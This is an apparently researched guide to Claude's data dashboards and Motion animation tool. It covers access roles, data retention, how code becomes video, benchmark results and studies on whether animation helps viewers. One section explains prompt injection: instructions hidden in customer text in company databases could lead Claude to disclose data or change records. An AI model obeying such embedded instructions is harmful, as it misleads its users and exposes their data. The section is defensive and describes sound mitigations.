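The first line creates a role, the second lets it into one part of the database, and the third lets it read one table. Someone with only this role can't look up salaries or change an order, however Claude words the query. The database enforces these limits itself, so they are a stronger guarantee than a setting in Claude.

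The data team can give Amira, Ben and Chloe the same read-only role, but each of them must sign in under their own name, or row-level security stops working. The database uses the role to limit which tables they can read, and the individual login to limit which rows they see.

In October, before Claude Dashboards had live sharing and certified queries, Tabular Editor judged that governance and compliance problems would probably make the tool a difficult choice for large companies, and that it better suited individuals and small teams. Both features make dashboards easier to use across a large company, but live sharing adds a new way to show people data they shouldn't see.

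### What leaves the source, and who keeps it

Query results leave the source even without a full export, whether they are three regional totals or the names of Dana's ten largest customers. Claude also sees table and column names, and a table name like "planned_closures" can itself be revealing.

The results pass through the connector's MCP server on the way to Anthropic's systems. If another company runs that server, that company handles the results too. Some of the data may also remain on the viewer's computer, since the browser saves the figures in Claude Code artifacts.

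Anthropic stores artifacts on its own infrastructure. An organisation's owners can set separate retention periods for private and shared artifacts. The Claude Code guide describes this setting for Team and Enterprise plans, but Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* lists data retention controls as Enterprise-only, so a Team customer should check which settings its account has. The guide gives no default period. It also doesn't cover the conversations in which Claude built the artifacts, and those conversations can contain the same query results.

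On a business plan, "private" content is hidden from colleagues, but the employer can still access it. Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?* explains that the Primary Owner, who is in charge of the organisation's account, manages all the data in it and can request exports of users' data. Enterprises can also retrieve the content of artifacts with a compliance tool.

A personal plan is an agreement between Anthropic and the individual, and it doesn't include the data processing agreement that comes with business plans. If an employee connects customer records to a private Pro account, the company therefore has no contract with Anthropic about those records, and no administrator can delete them when the employee leaves.

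Anthropic also uses data from the two kinds of plan differently. In a research pilot this year, it analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations each for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. All came from Free, Pro and Max users rather than Team, Enterprise or developer customers. Staff reviewed the grouped results before sharing them. Users on personal plans can also opt in to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. An employee who has opted in and then connects a company database to the same account makes that choice for the company's data too.

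### Instructions hidden in the data

Company databases contain text from people outside the company, such as support messages, application forms, and emails that salespeople paste into Salesforce. If any of that text contains an instruction addressed to an AI model, Claude may follow it while reading the data for a dashboard. This is called prompt injection. It is hard to prevent because a language model receives both the user's request and the database contents as text, and has to work out which to follow.

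Hidden instructions in the data pose the greatest risk when Claude reads it, which happens while Claude builds or changes a dashboard and when a page calls Claude for new commentary. A refresh that only reruns saved queries doesn't use a model, so hidden instructions can't mislead one.

The damage a hidden instruction could do depends on what Claude can do at that moment. With a read-only connector to one table of sales figures, the likely result is a misleading chart or comment. If Claude can also read other systems or send messages, the instruction could lead it to disclose information or change records.

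Anthropic limits that damage by restricting which connectors and tools an artifact may use. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to scan third-party plugins and skills for malicious content, but these scans don't cover the rows in their own databases.

These measures limit what a successful attack can do, but they don't make attacks less likely to succeed. Anthropic's guides to artifacts and sharing give no success rate for attacks on dashboards. A rate measured on another Claude tool would be a poor substitute, because the rate depends on the model, the text it reads and the tools available to it.

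A company can lower the risk without knowing the rate. The data team can leave free-text columns out of the tables that Claude reads, because a chart of complaints per week needs only their dates. Whoever builds the dashboard can turn on only the connector it needs, as the tester at tl;dv did, and start in a new chat so files and instructions from earlier work don't affect the result. If a dashboard needs customers' own words, someone should read it before sharing it, and Claude shouldn't have access to any tool that sends or changes anything while it builds the page.

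## How does Claude Motion make an animation without a video model?

When someone asks for an animation, Claude writes a program that sets what appears on the screen at each moment. Software then draws the program's output as a series of still images and joins them into an MP4 file. Anthropic hasn't explained how Motion turns the code into an MP4, but it very probably works much like similar tools that have public documentation.

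### From a quarterly report to a 30-second video

Take Anthropic's example of a quarterly report for a company-wide meeting, and suppose the report is 20 pages long. Revenue rose from €4.0 million to €4.8 million, the company gained 600 customers, and it will soon open an office in Madrid. An employee types /motion, attaches the report and writes:

> Turn this into a 30-second explainer for Thursday's all-hands. Start with revenue, then new customers, then the Madrid office.

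The command is a shortcut. According to Anthropic's help page about artifacts, users can also find the Motion template in the same places as the Data template, or ask for an animation in a chat. The page mentions designs, decks and documents for phones but not animations, so a computer is the safer choice.

Claude's biggest decision is what to leave out. At a normal speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, 30 seconds is enough for 75 words, and a 20-page report may have 8,000. A workable plan at 30 frames (still images) a second might be:

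| Time | Frames | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 seconds | 0–119 | The title, "Our third quarter" |
| 4–14 seconds | 120–419 | A bar that grows to €4.8 million |
| 14–22 seconds | 420–659 | "600 new customers" |
| 22–30 seconds | 660–899 | A map with Madrid marked on it |

Programmers who make videos in code often plan them this way. In *Launch video on X*, an example from the makers of Remotion, a popular framework for such videos, one scene lasts 150 frames, or 5 seconds, and its title, tagline, input box and controls fade in one after another. Anthropic doesn't say whether Motion shows users a plan, but the employee can ask for one before Claude builds anything, while scenes are still easy to move.

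The first version plays like a short video. The employee should compare every number with the report, because Claude chose and copied them. If the revenue scene goes by too quickly or the title has a typo, the employee can fix it in the editor or ask Claude to. Anthropic says that when Claude changes one detail, such as a word, a number or the timing, the rest stays the same. To try a completely different approach, the employee can edit an earlier message. That creates a second version of the chat with its own artifacts and keeps the first animation.

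When the animation is ready, the employee clicks "Export" and downloads the MP4, which plays in presentation software and on almost any device. The objects in the animation can't be edited in that file, so if finance corrects revenue to €4.7 million on Wednesday evening, the employee has to change the animation in Claude, export it again and replace any copies colleagues already have.

### Objects, keyframes and easing

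A coded animation is made of objects, such as a title, a bar and a label. Each object has properties, including position, size, colour and transparency. A timeline sets when these properties change.

Claude doesn't need to specify every frame. It writes keyframes, which each set the value of a property at one moment, and the computer interpolates, or works out the values in between. The revenue bar needs only two keyframes, one that sets its height to 0 pixels when it starts to grow and one that sets it to 240 pixels 1.5 seconds later.

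At 30 frames a second, the bar grows for 45 frames. Let t be the fraction of that time that has passed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. At frame 15, t is 15/45, or one third. The simplest interpolation multiplies 240 by t, which gives 80 pixels. The bar then rises at a constant speed and stops abruptly, which looks mechanical.

Animators therefore use easing, a function that changes the pace of a movement but not where it starts or ends. This one starts fast and slows down:

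e(t) = 1 − (1 − t)³

At frame 15, the calculation is:

e(1/3) = 1 − (2/3)³ = 1 − 8/27 ≈ 0.704

height = 240 × 0.704 ≈ 169 pixels

| Frame | Time | Height at constant speed | Height with easing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.17 s | 27 | 71 |
| 15 | 0.5 s | 80 | 169 |
| 30 | 1 s | 160 | 231 |
| 45 | 1.5 s | 240 | 240 |

With easing, the bar covers 70% of the distance in the first third of the time. It sets off at three times its average speed and comes to a gentle stop. In JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, the whole movement takes a few lines:

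```js
function barHeight(frame) {
  const t = Math.min(frame / 45, 1);
  const eased = 1 - (1 - t) ** 3;
  return 240 * eased;
}
```

"Math.min" stops t from going above 1, so the bar stays at its full height for the rest of the scene.

Programmers often leave this arithmetic to a library, a collection of ready-made code. With Motion, a JavaScript library separate from Claude Motion, they specify an object, its new position and a type of movement, and the library calculates the frames. One type is a spring, which makes the object go slightly past its target before it settles. That can suit a logo, but a revenue bar that should stop at €4.8 million would briefly show €5.04 million if it went 5% too far.

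Even without a bounce, a growing bar shows wrong values until it reaches its final height. If the label counts up with the bar, it reads "€3.4 million" at frame 15. Viewers of the full video will hardly notice, but anyone who takes a screenshot at that moment gets a wrong figure. The employee can ask Claude to show "€4.8 million" on the label from the start and animate only the bar.

### From code to a video file

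Motion's code very likely runs as a web page, as Claude's other artifacts and the animations from Claude Design do. According to Animation Machine, a tool that converts Claude Design's animations to video, those animations are self-contained files in HTML, the language that describes the contents of a web page.

A browser normally plays an animation in real time. Before each redraw, it runs the page's code, which positions the objects for that moment. At 30 frames a second, it has 33 milliseconds per frame. If a complicated scene takes 100 milliseconds to draw, the browser skips frames, and a recording of the screen would be jerky.

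A program that renders the page as video avoids this by controlling the clock:

1. It loads the page with its fonts and images and sets the time to zero.
2. It draws the first frame and saves it as an image.
3. It moves the time forward by a thirtieth of a second, then draws and saves the next frame.
4. It repeats this until it has all 900 frames.
5. An encoder compresses the images and joins them into a video file, with a soundtrack if there is one.

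Animation Machine replaces the browser's timing function with one that advances a frame at a time, so the finished video plays smoothly even when drawing is slow. At 100 milliseconds per frame, the 30-second explainer takes 90 seconds to draw.

An uncompressed full HD frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) takes up about 6.2 MB, so 900 frames take up 5.6 GB. Encoders save most of that space by storing the changes between frames instead of each frame in full. Simple graphics compress especially well, because almost nothing changes while a finished bar stands still.

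HyperFrames is an open-source tool from the video company HeyGen. *HyperFrames by HeyGen*, its page in Anthropic's connector directory, describes it as turning HTML code into videos and lists two operations, "compose" and "render_video". HyperFrames renders the videos with a browser and ffmpeg, a free video encoding program, according to *Claude-Powered Video Editing*, an online guide. Claude users can add HyperFrames as a connector, so Pro subscribers should be able to make animations without Motion. The listing doesn't mean that Motion uses HyperFrames.

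Manovella's *Product films, written as code* describes another approach, used in a plugin for Claude Code. A function, "seek(t)", draws the complete picture for any time t without playing what comes before. To imitate a film camera's motion blur, the plugin draws 16 slightly different moments for each frame and blends them. The explainer's 900 frames would need 14,400 drawings.

Drawing frames separately works only if the same moment always produces the same picture. If Claude adds falling confetti and the code picks new random positions for every frame, the confetti will flicker instead of fall. The code has to choose the random numbers once and reuse them.

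It also makes an animation easier to check. *After Effects kommt auf meine Löschliste* (Januschewsky, 2026), a German workshop on making animations with Claude Code, recommends a contact sheet, a single image with many frames side by side. For the quarterly explainer, the employee could ask Claude for a still of each of the four scenes and compare them with the report instead of pausing the video.

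Animation tools differ in where they render the video. Replit, whose tool for programmers also makes animations from prompts, renders them on its own servers, so users can keep working during rendering. The design tool Moda encodes MP4 files in the user's browser and switches to its servers if the browser can't do it. Anthropic hasn't specified which method Motion uses. Replit warns that a complex animation may take several minutes to export, so an export started just before a meeting may not finish in time.

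### How a video generation model differs

A video generation model, such as Google's Veo, produces the pixels of the footage directly. It has learned from many videos what moving pictures look like, and it generates new ones to match a prompt. A 30-second video in full HD contains about 1.9 billion pixels, and the model sets the colour of each one. The video contains no separate bar, label or keyframe that a user could select.

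If the employee asked such a model for a bar marked "€4.8 million", it might well draw the right characters, but nothing would link them to the number 4.8 or make the bar the right height. To correct the figure to €4.7 million, the employee would have to generate the shot again or have a model repaint part of it, and other details could change too.

In code, Claude can store the number once and use it for both the bar and the label:

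```js
const revenue = 4.8;
const finalHeight = revenue * 50;
const label = `€${revenue.toFixed(1)} million`;
```

Changing 4.8 to 4.7 in the first line changes the label and shortens the bar from 240 pixels to 235. The colours, the map and any music stay the same. Similarly, to make the bar grow for 2 seconds instead of 1.5, Claude changes 45 frames to 60, and the computer recalculates every height in between.

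Whether correcting a label also changes the height of its bar depends on how Claude writes the code. If Claude enters the height and the label separately, correcting the label leaves the bar at its old height. After changing a number, the employee should check the chart as well as the text.

New words can also be too long for the old layout. Synthesia's *How do I create motion graphics* warns that translated text in its video tool may overlap other content because the tool doesn't resize it. Motion could have the same problem if "Sales" becomes "Subscription revenue" and everything else stays where it was.

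Code reliably displays the exact number Claude put in, even if Claude took it from the wrong row of the report.

### Why code can't supply realistic footage

Claude can draw a simple figure from circles and lines, but it can't describe a convincing person in a few hundred lines of code. A bar needs only a position, a width, a height and a colour, while a colleague walking through an office needs a face, hair, clothes that fold, light from the window, and a body that shifts its weight with each step. Film studios do create realistic people with computer graphics, but they start from detailed 3D models that can take artists months to make.

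Video generation models are much better suited to that job. Google's Veo 3.1 also generates audio with its footage, according to the 2025 newsletter *Skills remakes Claude with custom instructions*. In March 2026, OpenAI's Sora 2 could make clips of up to 20 seconds with user-defined characters, as *Claude gains interactive charts and diagrams across all plans* reported.

A tool can combine the two methods. Replit's animations are code, but its AI agent can also generate images and video clips and place them in the animation. So Motion's lack of generated footage and AI-generated people is partly Anthropic's choice. Anthropic says it built Motion for "explaining your own work" and that Motion animates text, charts, shapes and images. The employee could therefore have a photograph of the Madrid office slide into the last scene, but Anthropic doesn't mention adding existing video clips.

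Vibe Motion, a tool from the video company Higgsfield in which Claude writes Remotion code, has the same strengths and limits. AutoAE, which offers competing animation templates, considers it great for text and data graphics but says it doesn't produce cinematic 3D scenes. AutoAE has an interest in pointing out that limit, but it is one to expect when short programs produce the animation.

### Length, sound, resolution and branding

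Anthropic's launch announcement and help page give few technical details about Motion. Its separate guide, *Get started with Claude Motion*, is the best place to look for current limits. TestingCatalog's short summary of that guide covers plans, editable code, MP4 export and administrator controls, but no technical specifications.

| Feature | Anthropic's announcement and help page on Motion | Similar tools |
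|---|---|---|
| Length | An example of 30 seconds, but no maximum | Synthesia: up to 30 seconds. Moda: no cap on MP4 files encoded in the browser |
| Sound | No information | Januschewsky: music in an animation from Claude Code |
| Resolution | No information | Replit: 720p or 1080p. Vibe Motion: up to 4K, according to AutoAE |
| Frame rate | No information | Replit: 30 or 60 frames a second |
| Fonts | No information | Synthesia: fonts from the company's brand kit |
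| Brand styles | Design systems for designs and decks, with no mention of animations | Synthesia: colours from the brand kit |

The gaps in the middle column, such as the one for sound, don't mean that Motion lacks these features. Januschewsky wrote one sentence, added that everything should be in German, and got a 15-second animation with its own music from Claude Code. So Claude can add music to an animation when it has the right tools, but we don't know from this whether Motion has them. Users can also add voiceover and music afterwards in Runway, one of the video editors that can open Motion's animations, according to gen-ai.news' *Runway is in Claude Motion* (2026).

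Resolution matters most when the video goes on a big screen. Code can redraw text and shapes sharply at any size because it recalculates their outlines. An MP4 has a fixed resolution, so a 720p file can look soft on a large meeting room's wall. A small logo or photograph looks soft at any video resolution if Claude has to enlarge it.

Fonts can change during export. If the browser that draws the page can't access a font, it substitutes another, whose letters may be wider, so a headline that fitted on one line may need two. A company with its own typeface should check that it displays correctly in the exported file as well as the preview.

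Companies that have loaded a design system into Claude can't assume that Motion will use it, since Anthropic mentions only designs and decks as using it. An employee can put the brand's colours and font names in the prompt and attach the logo. For animations in Claude Code, Januschewsky considers a short file of rules written by the user to be the most important part of the set-up. A company could reuse similar rules in every animation request.

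The quickest way to answer most of these questions is to make a five-second test animation with the company's logo, font and longest product name, export it, and play it on the meeting-room screen.

### Data stories and narrated videos in Claude Data

In November, Claude Data gained narrated videos, which start from a company's metrics. A Motion animation can start from a report, a process or just an idea. Besides data stories, Claude Data can write letters from the same sources, according to Anthropic's help page.

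For the company in the example, a data story might begin: "Revenue rose 20% last quarter to €4.8 million. Spain accounted for half of the increase." Claude can support both sentences with queries to the data warehouse. If Claude added that an advertising campaign caused the growth, a table of revenue by country couldn't confirm that claim. Explanations of why a number changed therefore need the closest attention when users review a draft.

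Narration makes corrections harder. Changing €4.8 million to €4.7 million in a silent animation affects a label and a bar, but in a narrated video the software also has to produce the spoken sentence again. If the new sentence is longer, the pictures after it have to start later, or the narrator will still be talking about revenue when the map of Madrid appears.

Recorded narration will contain the old figures until someone replaces it, just like a headline typed into a dashboard as plain text. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement or help page whether Claude Data updates its videos, which voices and languages it offers, or whether the videos use the same animation code as Motion. The help page lists MP4 as the export format for animations but lists none for narrated videos, so a team that needs a file should check before choosing Claude Data.

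Motion suits the quarterly report better because the information about the Madrid office and the story the company wants to tell are in a document. For a monthly revenue update, Claude Data has the advantage of fetching the figures itself and letting users inspect the queries behind its charts.

At the end of November, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* still excluded Motion from every individual plan, including the $200-a-month Ultra plan.

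## How good are animations written as code, and do they help viewers understand?

The best AI models now write animation code that runs about 19 times in 20 and follows most of a detailed brief. In some of the results, text still overlaps and movement is out of sync with the words it should illustrate. Even a flawless animation may not help viewers understand. Movement can help people follow a simple change from one chart to the next, but people who have to compare many values do better with a still chart.

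### Fifteen models, one attempt each

*Code2Video-Compass* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most relevant test for Motion. In it, 15 AI models were given 1,054 videos to make, including explainers, product demonstrations and animated data. The instructions were typically a few hundred words long and specified the exact text, the data and the order of events. Each model wrote its code in one attempt, without running it or seeing the result, and Remotion turned the code into a video.

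For 360 of the tasks, the models had only written instructions. The table shows how a selection of them did on those tasks.

| Model | Videos that rendered | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.4% | 91.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.2% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.3% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.3% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 51.9% | 33.0% |

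For the last column, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash checked each video against a list of up to 16 requirements. A video that failed to render scored zero. Among the videos that rendered, Claude Opus 5.5 met about 97% of the requirements (0.915 ÷ 0.944). At that rate, it would miss about one requirement in every two videos that had 16 requirements each.

The ranking of the models also depends on whether failures are counted. Across all 1,054 tasks, the finished videos from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.19 out of 5 for quality, and those from Opus averaged 4.04. But Astra's code failed more often, and with failures counted as zero, Opus leads by 3.87 to 3.62. Three quarters of Opus's failures were errors while the code was running. Software can detect such errors and send them back to the model, so someone using a finished product should see fewer failures than the table shows.

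An AI judge can be wrong about what makes a good video, so Chen and colleagues also had three people rate 200 of the videos. The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the human ones (1 would be perfect agreement), both for following instructions and for quality. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the models tested, but it came only fifth on the written tasks, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own videos much.

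Scores generally fell as tasks got harder. Models did fairly well when an object or number had to stay the same from one scene to the next, but noticeably worse when it had to stay consistent through many changes. In a quarterly explainer, for example, the revenue figure in the opening chart has to match the one in the closing summary.

The test also doesn't measure how well a model chooses the facts and the order of events, because Chen and colleagues supplied both. Claude has to choose them when an employee attaches a 20-page report, which is a hard part of Anthropic's own example.

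### Where animated charts go wrong

Mahbub, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested eight models specifically on animated charts. For *DATAREEL*, they collected 328 short examples from YouTube channels such as Vox and The Wall Street Journal. They gave each model the data behind each chart, its message, its length and a picture of its style, and asked it to write a web page that animated the data and showed subtitles.

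Claude Opus 4.5, which is older than the Opus model in the table above, was the only model whose pages never produced a code error. The weakest model's pages had errors 40% of the time. Claude averaged 3.8 out of 5, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.3. Another Gemini model gave these scores after reading the code, without watching the videos, so Gemini's lead over Claude is less certain than the large gap between the best and worst models.

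The researchers also looked at 25 working videos from each model. Four faults kept coming up:

- Some charts never moved, especially those from smaller models.
- The movement started well after the subtitle that described it.
- Text, axes and legends overlapped or ran off the edge of the picture.
- The video ignored the style it was supposed to copy. Claude often used a purple background, whatever the picture showed.

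Some charts also flickered or appeared far from the centre of the screen. A few videos were missing their background because the model had made up the image's web address.

Nobody seems to have measured how often these charts misstate the data. Mahbub and colleagues told the models not to invent or change values, but didn't publish how many charts broke this rule. *DataMagic* (2026) describes a system that makes videos from business tables of up to 150,000 rows. The paper excludes video generation models from its comparison because they can't ensure accurate numbers, but none of its own five quality ratings (intent, insight, narrative, animation and aesthetics) is specifically for correct values.

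A chart can mislead even when every label is right. In the earlier quarterly report, revenue rose 20%, from €4.0 million to €4.8 million. The second bar is 1.2 times as tall as the first if the vertical axis starts at zero, but 2.6 times as tall (1.3 ÷ 0.5) if it starts at €3.5 million, which makes revenue appear to have more than doubled. In a video, the bar may be gone before anyone reads the axis. Whoever approves the animation should check where the axis starts as well as the numbers.

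### Does it help to show the model its own frames?

A model that writes animation code positions elements by coordinates and can't see where they end up. In a November test of Claude Fable 5.2, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers*, Zieminski (2026) asked for a logo with its measurements marked. Claude put one label underneath a thick line, where nobody could read it. The code looked correct because it included the label.

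Layout was already a weak point in early 2025. *TheoremExplainAgent* (2025) describes a system that plans and animates explanations of mathematical and scientific theorems. The system succeeded most often with OpenAI's o3-mini, but the arrangement of objects on the screen remained a problem. According to *ManimCode* (2026), TheoremExplainAgent uses rendering errors to repair its code, while a newer system, ManimAgent, also reviews the rendered frames. Reviewing frames can catch problems that don't cause errors, such as overlapping labels.

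The best evidence that reviewing frames helps comes from Mahbub and colleagues, who divided the work among four copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One planned the video, a second checked the plan, a third wrote the code, and the last reviewed the rendered video and sent corrections to the coder. In a blind comparison, two of the researchers then judged 150 of these videos against ones the same model made from a single prompt. One researcher preferred the video made by the four copies 111 times, and the other did so 108 times.

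An AI judge preferred it 138 times. When the researchers removed both checkers, that number fell to 117, and wins for visual quality fell from 103 to 67. One of the checkers reviewed the plan, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with checking the frames. But a clipped label can't be seen in a plan, so checking the frames probably accounts for much of the gain in visual quality. The full process cost about $1.50 per video instead of $0.20.

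Timing improved less than appearance. One of the two researchers found no statistically significant difference in how well the subtitles matched the movement. Zieminski's experience suggests this is because Claude can review still images but can't watch a video play. Sending it one screenshot fixed most of the layout problems. She recommends asking for a strip of frames, much like the contact sheet Januschewsky uses. The strip can show that a bar has started to grow before its label appears, but a person still has to watch the video to judge whether the pace feels right.

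### Has anyone tested Claude Motion?

Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have published a test of Claude Motion that includes both the prompt and the resulting animation. ctsd's *Claude Motion* (2026), an article from a German consultancy, has "Praxistest" (practical test) in its title but contains neither, so it offers no evidence about quality. ctsd expects a two-minute explainer to take hours instead of days but doesn't report that anyone has made one. It also describes export as unclear, although Anthropic had announced MP4 downloads nearly three weeks earlier. Its advice to try Motion on harmless material first is sensible.

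Hands-on accounts of Anthropic's other tools are more informative. In *Claude Design Animations Is the Most Underrated AI Video Tool*, Cupareanu (2026) describes making ten videos in two days with Claude Design's animation template, despite having no motion graphics skills. The finished videos show that a beginner can get results quickly, but, like Kevin's tutorial, they don't show how often the template fails.

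Zieminski's test is more useful here because she published the raw output and its faults. She gave Claude seven briefs, four for still graphics and three for motion. The poster and the logo each passed after one correction, and six of eight icons were good enough. She rated Claude best at things you can describe with a grid, including charts and easing. But she had Claude write graphics code directly, so her results don't cover Motion's editor or export.

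A company with access to Motion could learn more in an afternoon by asking for the same kind of explainer from each of five past reports, counting the wrong numbers and layout faults in each first draft, and timing how long an employee takes to fix them.

### Why animated lessons often disappoint

*Animation* (Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt, 2002) reviewed experiments that used animation to teach complex systems, such as electronic circuits, blood circulation and computer programs. Many found no benefit. Where animation did better than still pictures, the comparison was usually unfair, because the animation contained more information or came with something else that helps people learn, such as interactive controls.

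In one experiment, school students learned Pythagoras' theorem from a picture on paper, an animation that jumped from step to step, or an animation that moved continuously. The students who saw the continuous animation did best, but only their version showed how each shape turned into the next. The other students had to work that out. A set of still pictures that included the missing steps might have taught the theorem just as well.

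Other experiments tested help for a computer program. People who watched animated demonstrations finished the training faster than those who read text, but were slower at doing the tasks themselves. A week later, the readers had improved and the viewers had got worse. Watching had let the viewers follow along without thinking much about the steps.

Tversky and colleagues explain these results with two principles:

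- **Congruence:** the structure and content of a graphic should match the idea that the viewer is meant to form.
- **Apprehension:** viewers should be able to perceive and understand the graphic readily and accurately.

Animation has an advantage on the first principle when the subject is change over time, but it often fails the second because it moves too fast or shows too much at once. The review gives the example of galloping horses, which painters drew incorrectly for generations because nobody could see what the legs were doing. Viewers have a better chance of following an animation if they can pause and replay it, which an audience in a meeting can't do.

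The review covers lessons about complicated systems, and a bar chart is much simpler. Later research on teaching is also less one-sided than the review. The eLearning Coach, a website for training-course designers, describes the findings as mixed and sometimes contradictory. Poor design may be part of the reason. The site cites a 2013 analysis of 430 medical animations, in which only about half followed the main recommendations for teaching with multimedia and most had no controls for the learner.

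*Code2Video* (2025), a paper on AI-written animation, reports that writing educational videos as code raised scores on a quiz about their content by 30%. In a study with people, videos from its full system, in which AI agents plan, code and correct the video, led to better quiz scores than professional tutorials. These results are encouraging for code as a way to make videos, but they only compare videos with other videos, so they don't show whether a still picture would have worked as well.

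### What happens when charts move

Experiments with charts are closer to what Motion does. In *Animated Transitions in Statistical Data Graphics*, Heer and Robertson (2007) studied transitions between charts in which each bar or point moves to its new place, instead of the new chart replacing the old one at once. In two controlled experiments, they found that such transitions can significantly improve how well people read the graphics.

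FlowingData's *is an animated transition from a scatter plot to a bar graph* (2008) describes a study of 26 people in which the most convincing evidence came from a measure of memory. The transitions included sorting, filtering and rescaling a chart, and changing its type. FlowingData warns that a badly designed transition can make viewers see a correlation that doesn't exist.

A year later, Robertson and another group of colleagues got a much less favourable result for longer animations. Robertson, Fernandez and colleagues (2008), in *Effectiveness of Animation in Trend Visualization*, used United Nations data on 18 or 80 countries from 1975 to 2000. They compared three displays:

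- an animation in which each country was a bubble that moved for ten seconds
- a still chart with every country's path drawn on top of the others
- "small multiples", a grid of little still charts with one country in each.

The 36 participants answered questions such as which two countries' income per person had risen and then fallen. Half explored the data themselves and could replay the animation. The other half watched a presenter, who pointed out a related trend before each question. The table shows the average time per answer.

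| Display | Watching a presenter | Exploring the data |
|---|---|---|
| Animation | 15.8 seconds | 83.1 seconds |
| Small multiples | 25.3 seconds | 45.7 seconds |
| Paths in one chart | 27.8 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

Overall, small multiples led to significantly more accurate answers than animation. Animation seems to have done better in presentations, but the audience couldn't replay it. When it ended, only the data for the final year stayed on the screen, so people had to answer from memory or guess. The tasks were hard for everyone, with an average accuracy of only 65%.

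Participants found the animation the most enjoyable and exciting of the three displays, even though they often lost track of the bubbles. If a manager asks colleagues whether they liked an animated report, they will therefore probably say yes, even if they didn't understand it. Asking them what changed and by how much would be a better test.

These results fit Heer and Robertson's, because following a few objects from one state to the next is easier than following 80 objects through 25 years of data. Robertson and colleagues advise presenters to use data that shows a clear pattern, with few points, no reversals, and objects that move together. They suggest that analysts study trends with small multiples first, then present the findings with animation.

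### A bar chart that changes from one quarter to the next

Suppose the company in the earlier example sells in four countries, and its revenue in millions of euros changes like this:

| Country | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Germany | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Spain | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Italy | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **4.0** | **4.8** |

The message is that Spain grew most and overtook Germany. This is a good case for animation because there are only four bars, they all rise, and one changes places with its neighbour. A viewer can follow Spain's bar as it moves instead of having to find it twice in two separate still charts.

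A common effect, in which all the bars grow from zero, wouldn't help. Revenue was never zero, so that movement doesn't represent anything in the data. By the principle of congruence, the bars should start at their second-quarter heights. The University of Washington's *CSE512 Animation*, a set of lecture slides, recommends making all movement meaningful and doing one thing at a time. The employee could give Claude these instructions:

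1. Show the second-quarter chart until people have had time to read it.
2. Raise all four bars to their new heights, and leave a thin line at each old height.
3. Once they have stopped, swap Spain and Germany.
4. Hold the last frame, with both quarters' values written on it.

The thin lines and written values mean nobody has to remember the first chart. They also make the last frame a complete still chart, which the employee can put in the written report.

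If people need to know how much each country grew, a still chart with the two quarters side by side is likely to work better than an animation. They can look back and forth between 1.1 and 1.2, whereas in an animation the old height disappears. A still chart is also likely to be better for anything people will read alone at their desks.

With 12 countries over eight quarters, the chart has 96 values, and some countries' values will probably rise and then fall. Participants in the 2008 experiment complained about such reversals. A grid of 12 small line charts would let colleagues find the exceptions themselves, and the employee could then animate the one or two countries that matter for the meeting.

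## Do the tools replace business intelligence and animation software?

Claude Data can answer many of the quick questions that people now use BI software for, but it lacks some of the controls that large companies use to maintain hundreds of reports. Claude Motion can replace animation software for simple motion graphics, but filmed footage and detailed editing still need other programs.

Anthropic doesn't present either tool as a full replacement. In October, it recommended Dashboards for quick, exploratory questions and described them as working alongside a company's BI and analytics software. In November, Nicholas Lin, a product head at Anthropic, was similarly modest about Claude Sheets, the company's new spreadsheet tool. He called it fairly basic and said Microsoft's and Google's products have their place for more complex work, according to *微软股价跳水，Anthropic上市前夕推出AI办公套件* (2026), a report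 from the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社).

### Which programs accept Claude's work?

When a question needs deeper analysis, a user can send the dashboard to another program and continue there. Animations have a similar hand-off. At launch, Anthropic named 15 partners that accepted one or the other:

| Claude's output | Partners at launch | What people use them for |
|---|---|---|
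| Dashboard | Amplitude, Mixpanel, PostHog | Tracking what visitors do in an app or on a website |
| Dashboard | Hex, Omni, Sigma | Analysing company data and building reports |
| Dashboard | Grafana | Monitoring technical systems such as servers |
| Dashboard | Perplexity | Searching and researching with AI |
| Animation | Adobe, Descript | Editing video |
| Animation | HeyGen, Higgsfield, invideo, Luma AI, Runway | Making video with AI |

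Anthropic promised five more "soon": Looker, Tableau and monday.com for dashboards, and Canva and Captions for animations. Power BI was on neither list. A company can build a Claude dashboard on its Power BI data, as Bakhshi did, but Anthropic hasn't announced a way to send the result back to Power BI.

Anthropic's list of announcements up to 17 November includes nothing about the arrival of the five promised hand-offs. Three of the companies do have other links with Claude, which are easy to mistake for them:

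- **monday.com**, a project management program, is a partner for Claude Sheets, so users can continue work on a spreadsheet there. Its app can also open inside Claude.
- **Canva**, a design program, can open inside Claude too.
- **Tableau** has a connector through which Claude can query its data. That moves data into Claude, whereas the promised hand-off would move a dashboard out.

Small additions don't always get their own announcement, so a customer who needs one of the five should check which destinations Claude offers in their account.

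### What does the other program receive?

The word "send" could mean several things. Suppose an analyst opens the signup dashboard from earlier in Hex and wants to know which countries caused the fall from 140 to 130 signups a day. What the analyst can do depends on what Claude hands over:

| Claude hands over | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| The finished page | Look at the two bars |
| The page and its saved results | Draw the two values differently, but not split them by country |
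| The query | Add a country column and run it again on the warehouse |

Anthropic says users can continue the analysis in the partner's program, which suggests that they receive more than an image. Anthropic doesn't specify in the announcement what else they receive.

Older hand-offs from Claude Design carried less. Miro, an online whiteboard, receives only the design, in a read-only frame. To change it, the user has to edit it in Claude and send it again. Replit imports a design as a single web page with its layout and styling, but without a database, stored data or working forms. Replit's AI agent then has to add those.

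The mechanism may be simple. One marketing and sales connector in Anthropic's directory has a tool called "import-claude-design-from-url". The name suggests that the partner's software fetches the design from a web address. But designs have no live queries, so dashboards may work differently.
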